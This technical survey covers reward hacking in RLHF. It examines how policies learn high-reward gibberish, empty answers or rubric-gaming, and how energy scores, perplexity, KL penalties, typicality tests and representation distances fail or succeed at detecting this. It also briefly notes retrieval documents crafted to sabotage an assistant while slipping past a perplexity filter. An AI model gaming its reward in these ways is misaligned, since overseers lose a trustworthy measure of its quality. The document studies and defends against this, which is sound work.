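Training on even one bad example can degrade a policy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on a single problem where a bare final answer earned a high reward. Average response length fell from 511 tokens to 46 in 58 steps, and accuracy on maths benchmarks dropped afterwards. A detector for strange text would probably miss this, since a short answer looks normal.

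In other cases the optimizer causes the collapse. Many training systems reuse responses written by a slightly older version of the policy. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traced a collapse to updates on the part of such responses that follows a token the current policy would almost never write. Excluding those later tokens from the updates prevented the collapse without any change to the reward.

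One way to distinguish these cases is to check whether the reward kept rising. In *Autorubric* (2026), a judged score rose from 0.77 to 0.83 over three passes through the training prompts, then fell to 0.70 by the fifth. KL divergence stayed bounded and the format remained stable. A policy that was exploiting its judge would have kept its score high, so unstable training is a more likely explanation. By contrast, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a rising reward for a search agent whose accuracy fell from about 27% to 20%. The reward was hand-built, and the agent collected points for searching, citing sources and following the format. Its output stayed well formed throughout.

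### What decides the outcome

The best evidence for the KL penalty is the GPT-2 experiment, in which training against the same classifier produced gibberish without the penalty and fluent text with it. The penalty offers less protection against short garbage, which can differ from normal text in only a few tokens. Suppose the starting model had a one-in-100,000 chance of writing "Solution" and stopping. At a penalty weight of 0.01, a policy that always did so would lose about 0.12 points to the penalty while receiving a reward of 1.

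The policy also has to sample garbage before reinforcement learning can strengthen it. Many normal solutions begin with an opener, so the policy can produce the opener alone just by stopping early. With a sentiment classifier, each extra cheerful word probably raised the score a little, so the GPT-2 policy could move gradually from fluent text to gibberish. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found seems much harder to reach, because shortened versions of it scored below good answers.

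A capable starting model writes fluent text at first, but it may stop doing so during training. Bukharin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both for the overtrained policy, which mostly stayed fluent, and for the attack policy, which learned to put gibberish in long answers. Only the attack policy's reward encouraged it to move away from fluent text. The small models in the sentiment experiments may have been easier to push into gibberish, but those experiments also used a cruder reward, so the effects of model size and reward are hard to separate.

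Training length is the hardest factor to judge from published runs. With the batch settings that Bukharin and colleagues list, 150 steps cover at most about 38,000 responses. Zhang and colleagues scored about 800,000 responses in their attack, and the standard GPT-2 runs used 2 million. A longer run might have found garbage that the overtrained policy missed. Steps aren't comparable between studies, but the *AdvJudge-Zero* run that later collapsed to empty answers produced only coherent solutions in its first 150 steps.

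## Energy scores tested as a detector for reward models

Using the energy score to detect unfamiliar inputs takes little computation, because it needs only a network's final outputs. On a reward model, it detects translated and scrambled text moderately well. But its formula implies that high-reward gibberish looks more familiar than a good answer, so the basic version can't guard against garbage text optimized for high reward.

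### Energy in image classifiers

A classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, defined the energy of an input $x$ with logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

A high energy marks the input as out-of-distribution (OOD). The largest logit dominates the sum used to compute the energy, so one large logit is enough to make the energy low.

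Training tends to produce such a logit for familiar images. Suppose the logits for a photo of a cat are 2, 1 and 0, with "cat" first. The usual loss raises the correct logit and lowers the others, and the changes add up to zero. After more training the logits might be 5, −1 and −1. Their average is still 1, but the energy has fallen from −2.4 to −5.0. Training hasn't directly raised a logit in this way for an image unlike the training data, so that image's largest logit is usually smaller.

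In one example, a classifier trained on small CIFAR-10 photographs had a softmax confidence of 1.0 for a normal test photo and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. The energies, −11.2 and −7.1, were much easier to tell apart. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, the average FPR@95 fell from 51.0% with softmax confidence to 33.0% with energy, while AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. The advantage depends on the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that energy worked best on one image classifier and the largest logit alone worked best on another.

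Liu and colleagues interpret low energy as a sign that an input is probable under the training distribution, but ordinary training does not guarantee this. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* that adding a constant to all of an input's logits can shift its energy by any amount without changing its predicted probabilities. Because the loss does not fix the energy, the method relies on how trained classifiers tend to behave.

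### Two responses in place of the classes

LeVine and colleagues adapted the score by treating the two responses in a pair as the classes:

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\big)$$

A higher $S$ again means the input is further out of distribution (OOD). Energy was chosen because it works even when a developer keeps the model's internals and training data private. It also detected scrambled text better than the pair's softmax confidence did.

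Writing $r_{\max}$ for the higher of the two scores and $g$ for the gap between them makes the formula easier to interpret:

$$S = -r_{\max} - \log\big(1+e^{-g}\big)$$

The logarithm is always between 0 and 0.69, so the energy of a pair is within 0.7 points of the negative of the higher reward.

The analogy with classes is weak because a high logit for "cat" indicates that an image resembles the cats in the training data, whereas a high reward indicates that people would prefer the response. Half of the responses in the training data are rejected ones, and the loss pushes their scores down. Hong and colleagues show that it pushes the final feature vectors of the chosen and rejected responses equally hard in opposite directions. This does lower $S$ for a training pair as the gap between their scores widens, much as in a classifier. But two bad answers that score −3 each have an energy of +2.3,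 and two good answers that score +3 each have one of −3.7, even if both kinds are equally common in the training data.

### Detecting translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine and colleagues tested the energy score on the same DeBERTa reward model and summaries as in their accuracy experiments. Normal pairs were in English, and the table averages the results for French, German and Spanish.

| What they translated | AUROC | FPR@95 |
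|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Text to summarize only | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

Suppose a user checks 900 English pairs and 100 pairs with translated summaries, and sets the threshold to accept 95% of the English ones. The detector would flag about 29 of the 100 translated pairs. It would also flag 45 English pairs, so only about two in five warnings would be correct.

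Some of those correct warnings would be unwelcome, because a user may have asked for a French summary of an English article, and the reward model still picked the better of two translated summaries about 66% of the time. The detector can separate English from French to some extent, but it can't separate usable text from unusable text.

Detection improved as LeVine and colleagues scrambled more words. The results for translation were close to those for text with about 15% of its words scrambled. Changes to the summaries were easier to detect than changes to the text they summarized.

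A simple explanation is that the reward model scores damaged summaries lower, and $S$ rises as the scores fall. This would also explain why translating only the source text was hard to detect, since this reward model's scores depended little on that text. If so, the detector works on garbage that already gets a low reward, where a user needs it least.

### What happens when the reward rises

The slope of the formula shows the problem:

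$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial r_0} = -\frac{e^{r_0}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}}$$

This is always negative, so $S$ falls whenever either reward rises. Anything that raises a text's score, including an attack, also makes the text look more familiar.

To give a sense of the size of the effect, the table puts the average scores from the TOMPA attack on the Llama-based reward model into the formula that LeVine and colleagues used. This calculation combines two studies, neither of which ran this test.

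| Pair | Rewards | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two random texts | −3.42 and −3.42 | +2.7 |
| A random text and a GPT-5 answer | −3.42 and 17.48 | −17.5 |
| Two GPT-5 answers | 17.48 and 17.48 | −18.2 |
| Two optimized texts, same token numbers | 33.64 and 33.64 | −34.3 |
| Two optimized texts, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 and 43.78 | −44.5 |

Any threshold between −18 and +2 would flag the two random texts and accept the two good answers. It would also accept both kinds of optimized gibberish, whose scores are farther from the threshold than those of the good answers.

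The second row shows a separate weakness of scoring responses in pairs. A random text paired with a good answer has almost the same energy as two good answers, because the higher reward dominates the sum. The energy score can therefore miss even obvious garbage when the other response is good.

Scoring each response separately would avoid this, but with a single response the formula reduces to $S = -r$, so the detector would only flag low rewards. It would rank all the shuffled-vocabulary gibberish from Zhang and colleagues as more familiar than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. In best-of-N sampling, it would never rate the winning response as more suspicious than the others.

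Using the energy as a penalty during training would be no better. If a developer subtracts $\lambda S$ from the reward of a single response, the result is

$$r - \lambda S = r + \lambda r = (1+\lambda)\,r$$

The supposed penalty multiplies the reward and strengthens the pressure to exploit it.

### Scores without a fixed zero

The energy also depends on the baseline for each prompt, which preference training does not fix, as *A-IPO* (2025) notes. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward for a prompt changes the energy $S$ to $S - c$. For example, raising rewards of 2.0 and 0.5 by 100 points each moves the energy from −2.2 to −102.2.

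If a constant shifts all of a model's scores, a user can account for it by choosing the threshold from that model's scores on normal text. Differences between prompts are harder to handle. If the reward model scores all answers to coding questions 5 points lower than stories, a single threshold will flag good code before it flags bad stories. Softmax confidence avoids this problem because it depends only on the gap between two scores.

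LeVine and colleagues tested the energy score on one reward model in 2023, and no later study appears to have tried it on a newer one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), an attempt to detect reward hacking, uses Mahalanobis distance instead. Most of the evidence about possible fixes for the energy score therefore comes from classifiers.

### Anchoring the scores

One fix is to train the network to keep the level of its outputs stable. Yang and colleagues did this for classifiers that label the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. They added penalties for differences in the length of the logit vectors and in the sum of the logits. On the citation network Cora, FPR@95 fell from 73.2% to 25.6% when the unfamiliar data came from altering the links between papers, but only from 30.8% to 29.4% when the data were papers from classes left out of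 training. The detector also mixes each node's energy with those of its neighbours, so one extreme value can distort several others. Reward models don't mix energies this way, so they might benefit less from the penalties.

Hong and colleagues used a batch penalty on reward models, but high and low scores in a batch can cancel, so the scores for individual prompts can still drift. Eisenstein and colleagues penalized the sum of each pair's scores, which controls this drift more directly, at least for prompts in the training data. Neither study tested whether its penalty helps an energy detector.

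Hong and colleagues tried anchoring scores with a loss that pushes every chosen response above zero and every rejected response below it. This gives zero a fixed meaning, but the resulting reward models were consistently less accurate than ones with ordinary training. A policy trained on rewards from a model with the batch penalty, by contrast, kept improving as measured by the gold model, while a policy trained on an ordinary reward model's scores stagnated in the second half of training.

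The scores can also be corrected after training. *TriScore* (2026), a method for image classifiers, subtracts each logit's average on normal data before computing the energy. A reward model has only one output, so subtracting a single average would shift every energy equally and leave the ranking of inputs unchanged. A useful correction would have to differ between prompts, for example by subtracting the score of a trusted answer to the same prompt.

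None of these repairs changes the direction of the energy score. After anchoring, gibberish that the reward model scores 26 points above a good answer still has lower energy than that answer.

### Flagging scores that are too high

A detector with two thresholds could flag energies that are unusually low or unusually high. Studies of attacks on image classifiers give some reason to check both. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) found that an attack usually raised the average logit, while *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection* (2019) found lower logits on attacked images. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends that developers track responses with unusually high rewards but little independent support, though this advice is not a tested detector.

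An upper limit on rewards would catch much of the TOMPA gibberish, but it would be hard to set. On the Llama-based model, GPT-5's story about a girl and her dog scored 30.6, 13 points above GPT-5's average and only 3 points below the average for gibberish with unchanged token numbers. A limit low enough to catch most of that gibberish could easily reject good stories too.

Comparing each response with a trusted answer to the same prompt would remove some of this variation, but it would still miss some gibberish. On the dog prompt, for example, the Qwen-based model scored gibberish only 1.2 points above GPT-5's story. A limit tight enough to catch that gap would also flag any real answer slightly better than the trusted one.

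Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, tested a method that also treats very high and very low scores as unreliable, although its energy is a different quantity. They train a small network to estimate how plausible a reward $r$ is for a response with feature vector $e$. For a new response, the method starts from the original reward if it lies between −2 and 2, and otherwise from a random value in that range. It then adjusts the reward in up to 50 steps to make it as plausible as possible.

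In one example, the original model gave a score of 10.59 to a speech arguing that one gender is superior and 7.10 to a polite refusal to write it. The new scores were 0.49 and 6.46, which ranked the refusal higher. During reinforcement learning with a 44-million-parameter reward model, the method delayed reward hacking and reached higher gold scores than the original model or ensembles of three, but reward hacking eventually appeared with every method.

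The range from −2 to 2 would make a poor detector by itself. The original model's training scores had a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 2.31. If they roughly followed a bell curve, about 40% of ordinary responses would fall outside the range. The plausibility network doesn't use a fixed range, but Lochab and Zhang trained it only on ordinary responses and the original model's own scores for them. Its estimate of how plausible a reward is for gibberish is therefore also an extrapolation.

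### Training with outlier examples

Liu and colleagues had much more success when they showed the classifier unfamiliar images during training. They fine-tuned it with an extra loss that sets a maximum energy $m_{\text{in}}$ for normal images and a minimum energy $m_{\text{out}}$ for outliers:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x))^2\big]$$

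The outliers came from a large collection of web images, excluding any that also appeared in the normal data. Average FPR@95 fell from 33.0% to 3.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. Classification accuracy hardly changed.

This loss would also fix the score's zero point in a reward model. For a single response, where the energy is $-r$, setting $m_{\text{in}}=-2$ and $m_{\text{out}}=2$ would push every normal response above a reward of 2 and every garbage example below −2. But a single score can't always measure both how good a response is and how familiar it is. Normal responses include insults and dangerous instructions, and a developer may reasonably want those to score below harmless nonsense. The Gemma-based model that Christian and colleagues studied did score slurs below code fragments.

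No published experiment seems to have tried this loss on a reward model. The classifier results also come from fixed tests, where nobody searched for images that would fool the detector. Such a search did find images that fooled the classifiers Hein and colleagues trained on plain noise.

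## Density estimates and distance measures

A density estimate measures how probable a text is. A distance measure shows how far a text's internal representation lies from those of normal responses. Neither has the energy score's built-in flaw of treating a higher reward as a sign of familiarity. But a language model can rate repetitive garbage as more probable than a good answer, and the best results for distance measures come from fluent text.

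### Perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, in nats. A perplexity of 13 means the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among 13 equally likely tokens. The usual detector flags text with a perplexity above a threshold.

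This detector reliably catches random tokens. If every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ is equally likely to come next, the average negative log-probability per token is at least $\log V$ under any language model, because a model can raise the probability of some tokens only by lowering that of others. With 128,000 tokens, this minimum is about 11.8 nats.

Perplexity can also catch strings found with gradients. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for 133-token strings that score well on Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Their best string had a log probability of −1,339.7 nats under Llama 2, or about −10.1 per token. Tokens drawn uniformly at random from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 would average at most −10.4, so the string was barely more probable than random text.

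Repetitive garbage, however, can have low perplexity, because a language model can soon predict the repeated tokens from context. For example, if a string has 10 random tokens at 10 nats each, followed by 190 tokens that repeat them at 0.1 nats each, the total is 119 nats, or about 0.6 per token, which gives a perplexity of 1.8. The 0.1 nats is illustrative, but any similar value would put this string far below the threshold.

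The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found probably lies between these cases. When the prompt asked for the worst thing about being a graduate student, one attack produced text that repeated a reserved token, some apostrophes and the Czech word for "everything", with small variations. It scored 36.5, compared with 28.8 for GPT-5's answer. A language model could probably predict the later repeats easily, but Zhang and colleagues report no perplexity figures, and nobody else seems to have measured them.

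Optimized text can also be fluent. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on documents written to sabotage an assistant that retrieves documents before answering. On one set of questions, the filter's AUROC was 54.8%, close to guessing. The clean documents had an average perplexity of 29.0 and varied widely, while the attack documents clustered around 12.2. On a second set, the AUROC was 76.0%. On a third, about finance, the filter missed every attack, and flagging low-perplexity documents instead would have removed the most reliable ones.

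### When unfamiliar data look more probable

Density estimates can fail even when nobody is trying to make them fail. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the classifier experiments. They then measured the probability it assigned to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to pictures of house numbers, which it had not been trained on. They used bits per dimension, which is lower for more probable images.

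| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A color image of this size has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model gave a typical house-number image a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical photograph from its training set. A detector that flags low-density images would do worse than guessing here.

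Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem in two other kinds of image model, and stopping training early did not prevent it. The effect was asymmetric, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to the photographs. For a restricted class of models, they could explain the gap in probability by the average and variance of each data set and the curvature of the model's density.

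One explanation is that the most probable inputs are not typical ones. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) illustrates this with a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. The density is highest at the center, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{d}$, because there is far more volume at that distance than near the center. In 3,072 dimensions, the shell is about 55 units from the center, and the log density at the center is about 1,536 nats higher than in the shell.

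Text works similarly. Suppose a language model's normal 200-token answers have a negative log-probability of about 1 nat per token, or 200 nats in total. Each one is less probable than the 119-nat repetitive string, but there are about $e^{200}$ of them, and together they make up nearly everything the model writes. Statisticians call this group the *typical set*.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes flagging inputs that are too probable as well as inputs that are too improbable. For a batch of $M$ inputs and a model with entropy $H$, which is the average cost of its own samples, the test flags the batch if

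$$\Big|-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(x_m)-H\Big|>\epsilon$$

The paper supports this with a model trained on images of clothing. The model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but nobody ever saw the model generate one.

A test of this kind could catch the repetitive string, since 119 nats is well below 200. But it is easy to evade. A string of 18 random tokens and 182 repeated ones would total about 198 nats, almost exactly the normal amount. The paper acknowledges the general problem that its test can fail when the foreign data's typical set lies inside the model's. This is more likely for a model with high entropy, because its typical set is larger.

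The test can also reject good data. *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs* (2024) set the threshold so that 95% of batches of 50 images from an image generator would pass. For every generator in the study, the training images failed, and images of house numbers sometimes came closer to passing than the training images did. A model's typical set can therefore differ from that of the data it was trained on.

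*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* adds that the typical set is hard to define for anything more complicated than a distribution with independent parts. One could first map complex data onto such a distribution, but the mapping may need to be far more accurate than generating plausible images requires. With text, how probable a normal answer is also depends on the prompt, since a good answer is much more predictable for a request to recite the alphabet than for a request to write a poem.

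In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues asked when a procedure that sees only normal data can approach the best possible detector for every kind of foreign data it might meet. They proved that this is impossible in several settings, including when normal and foreign data overlap, and found conditions under which it is possible. In the overlap, the best decision depends on how common the foreign data are, which can't be learned from the training data. This result matters more for fluent bad answers, which can be close to good ones, than for plain gibberish.

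### The KL penalty as a density guard

Ordinary RLHF already includes a density estimate. For one response, the reward after the KL penalty is

$$r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The middle term lowers the reward of text to which the reference model assigns low probability. The last term rewards variety in the policy's output. In experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, a similar bonus for variety alone did not stop GPT-2 from writing gibberish, so the middle term probably provides most of the protection.

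If the policy learns to write one string with near certainty, the last term disappears and the penalty is $\beta$ times the string's negative log-probability under the reference model, in nats. The table shows the penalty for three made-up 200-token strings with $\beta=0.05$. Each string is assumed to score 26 points above a good answer, which is the average gap for the shuffled-vocabulary attack on the Llama-based reward model.

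| String | Cost in nats | Penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random tokens | 2,000 | 100 | −74 |
| 18 random tokens, 182 repeated | 198 | 9.9 | +16.1 |
| 10 random tokens, 190 repeated | 119 | 6.0 | +20.0 |

The penalty makes the random string a terrible choice for the policy, but the rewards for the other two still far exceed their penalties. The second string's average penalty is also normal, so adding a typicality test would not remove the incentive to write it.

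The attack used strings of up to 2,048 tokens, and a 200-token string may not be able to score as high. At 2,048 tokens, an average penalty of just over 0.25 nats per token would cancel the 26-point gain, so only very repetitive gibberish would still produce a net gain at this weight.

Raising $\beta$ to 0.25 would give even the 119-nat string a penalty of about 30 points, more than it gains in reward. But a heavier penalty also discourages useful changes. The best summarization policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained moved up to 18 nats from their starting models, which would mean a penalty of up to 4.5 points at this weight.

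These figures show whether an optimizer would gain from producing garbage, but not whether it would find that garbage. For example, best-of-N sampling would essentially never return the 119-nat string, because its probability under the reference model is about $10^{-52}$.

### Heavy-tailed rewards

Kwa and colleagues asked whether the KL penalty could fail in a more extreme way, with a policy getting an enormous average reward while staying almost identical to the reference model. They call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

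The answer depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare among the reference model's own responses. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. Suppose a policy copies the reference model except that it writes responses with a reward of at least $t$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. If the reference model writes them with a much smaller probability $q$, the KL divergence is approximately

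$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q}$$

The table gives a made-up example with $\alpha=10/t$, so the rare responses always contribute at least 10 points to the average reward. It uses $q=t^{-3}$ for the heavy-tailed case and $q=e^{-t}$ for the light-tailed case.

| Reward $t$ | Share of responses | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
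| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with less and less KL divergence by writing rarer responses with higher rewards, whereas with a light tail the divergence required stays close to 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that with a heavy tail and a finite average reward, some policy reaches any given reward at any positive KL divergence, however small. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better than the reference model.

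They also proved a positive result. If both true quality and the reward model's error are light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the error is independent of quality, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. (The proof also assumes that the reward varies continuously.)

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. High-scoring garbage combines a large error with no quality, a form of dependence that the positive result excludes. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice and suggest that dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality decline during optimization.

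The negative result is also limited because real reward models have a maximum score, so their rewards can resemble a heavy-tailed distribution only up to that point. For the Qwen-based model that Hong and colleagues studied, the maximum of around 180 rules out most of the values in the table.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to real reward models by scoring 16,000 Llama responses with Starling and 30,000 random strings with both Starling and a smaller model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also calculated that if a policy wrote the best string from their search 1% of the time, its KL divergence would be about 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points.

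This is fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but weaker evidence against high-scoring garbage in general. A sample of 16,000 responses will usually miss anything much rarer than one in 16,000, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search could find higher rewards. Zhang and colleagues later found far larger gaps in newer reward models. A light tail also doesn't protect against a string like the 119-nat example, whose reward gain exceeds its penalty at an ordinary penalty weight even if rewards are limited.

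### Distance between internal representations

A detector can also look at the reward model's features instead of the probability of the text. The Mahalanobis distance of a feature vector $h$ from a reference set with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Suppose two features are uncorrelated, and normal responses have a standard deviation of 10 on the first and 1 on the second. A response 10 units from the average on the first feature alone has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is unremarkable, while a response 10 units from the average on the second alone has a distance of 10. The Euclidean distance is 10 in both cases.

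The choice between Mahalanobis and Euclidean distance can make a large difference. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Trust The Typical*, using embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning) of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. The AUROC was 94.4% with Mahalanobis distance and 73.3% with Euclidean distance.

Their full method uses nearest neighbors in three embedding models and trains only on safe text. On two sets of offensive posts, it wrongly flagged 2.0% and 3.5% of safe texts at a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful ones. The best competing methods wrongly flagged 75.2% and 61.7% of safe texts. However, the safe texts came from collections of instructions for chatbots, while the harmful texts came from separate data sets, so the detector may have partly recognized the source and style of the text. Ganguly and colleagues argue that adversarial prompts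 must depart from normal language, but the fluent attack documents that fooled the perplexity filter cast doubt on this.

For a reward model with a linear head, there is a useful connection between this distance and the score. If $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the reference set, then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$D(h)\ge\frac{|r-\bar r|}{s_r}$$

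A response that scores 10 standard deviations above normal must have a distance of at least 10. The energy score behaves in the opposite way.

However, normal distances also grow with the number of features. If the $d$ features follow a bell-shaped distribution, the squared distance of a normal response averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. With 4,096 features, the average is 4,096 and the standard deviation is about 91, so an extreme score that adds only 100 to the squared distance might be easy to miss. With 64 features, the standard deviation is about 11, and the same increase would stand out. A detector may therefore work much better on a compressed representation.

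### InfoRM

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* describes a reward model with such a representation, called InfoRM. The network first turns a prompt and response into a mean and a spread for each of a set of hidden values. It samples a vector $s$ from that distribution, and a small second network computes the reward from $s$. Training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)+\beta_{\text{IB}}\sum_{y\in\{y_c,y_r\}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

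The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second penalizes any information $s$ carries about the text, which pushes the network to keep only what helps predict preferences. The weight $\beta_{\text{IB}}$ sets the balance between the two terms and is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF.

The detector then compares a policy's responses with those of the model that training started from:

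1. It computes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the starting model's responses.
2. It computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new response.
3. It converts this distance into a p-value, the chance that a normal response would be at least as far away. The calculation assumes a bell-shaped distribution, for which squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution.
4. It flags responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01 and reports the share flagged.

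If the assumption held exactly, that threshold would flag about 1% of normal responses. To make it hold approximately, the researchers dropped outlying responses from the reference set. They also transformed the representations in a way that makes hacked responses stand out more. The p-values are therefore better suited to comparing stages of a training run than to estimating an exact false alarm rate.

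The researchers report that responses showing reward hacking were much farther from the starting model's responses than normal ones were, across 15 data sets and four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of responses flagged stayed low early in training and rose sharply as hacking appeared, so it could plausibly signal when to stop a run. Euclidean and cosine distance did poorly at separating hacked responses from normal ones.

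GPT-4 labeled responses as hacked using a list of signs such as excessive caution, missing the point of the question, and wordy or repetitive text. The results therefore show agreement between the distance and GPT-4's labels. They also mostly concern fluent failures, such as refusing harmless requests, which are very different from strings of code fragments.

The method also can't simply be added to an existing reward model, because outliers in a standard model's features did not reliably indicate hacking. The researchers attribute this to the many irrelevant details that those features retain. Their explanation fits the calculation above, in which an unusual value in one direction is hard to detect among thousands of features.

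During training, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the distance from the reward. The table shows how the resulting Llama 2 policy did against four alternatives, as judged by GPT-4. Each cell gives wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Alternative | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8% / 10.9% | 65.8% / 6.4% |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 66.3% / 9.6% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
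| InfoRM without a penalty | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 24.2% |

On helpfulness prompts, the distance penalty added little to InfoRM, but it did much better than a KL penalty. The researchers argue that a KL penalty restricts individual token choices too tightly, whereas the distance penalty lets a policy reword an answer as long as the answer's representation stays in the normal region. On harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some hacking, the distance penalty helped more, but its lead over the KL penalty was small.

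That freedom could be a weakness with garbage. The compression discards whatever doesn't help predict preferences among fluent responses, which could include the features that distinguish gibberish from language. Gibberish with a normal compressed representation would get a normal reward and no warning. Gibberish with an extremely high reward would be easier to detect, because the reward depends only on $s$, and vectors in the normal region should mostly produce normal rewards.

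### Prediction error as a measure of distance

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, detect unusual responses by training a second network to predict the reward model's internal features. They sampled answers to grade-school maths problems from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the predictor on those. Its error should be small for typical answers and larger for unusual ones. The adjusted reward is

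$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$$

where $T$ is the reward model's feature vector at an intermediate layer and $P$ is the prediction. The name "caution" refers to curiosity, a method in reinforcement learning that uses the same kind of error to reward exploration.

They tested it with best-of-N sampling and an OpenAssistant reward model. The table shows accuracy at $N=512$ on grade-school math problems (GSM8K), competition math problems (MATH-500) and varied, difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). They trained the predictor only on the grade-school problems.

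| Selected response | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Highest adjusted reward | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The last row leaves out the reward model entirely. On BigBench-Hard, this gave twice the accuracy of the adjusted reward, so at this $N$ the reward model was lowering accuracy even after the correction. The improvement from 1.7% to 11.0% came from relying less on the reward model. A developer who saw such a result would have more reason to replace the reward model than to add a detector.

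Choosing the most typical response had some value of its own. Every method has the same accuracy at $N=1$ because there is only one response to choose from. The reward model's best accuracy at any $N$ on BigBench-Hard was 17.3%, so a single random response was right at most about 17% of the time.

Part of the benefit comes from the format of the answers. The GSM8K prompt included an instruction to put the final number after four hash signs. In one example, the response with the highest reward out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that didn't follow this format, and the adjustment moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues say that selecting by prediction error alone at least filters out badly formatted responses. This is useful, but a simple format check could do some of the same filtering.

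Typical responses are good only if the language model usually answers well. If 70% of its responses to a problem make the same mistake and 5% give an unusual correct solution, a preference for typical responses would favor the mistake. It would also penalize an original story or an unusually clear explanation, which a reward model is supposed to recognize.

The choice of features also mattered. When the predictor had to match a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model, final accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors had about half the prediction error of smaller ones but led to lower final accuracy, at 78.4% and 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues think the larger predictors became too good at predicting features of unfamiliar text. Very repetitive garbage might cause a similar problem if its features are easy to predict.

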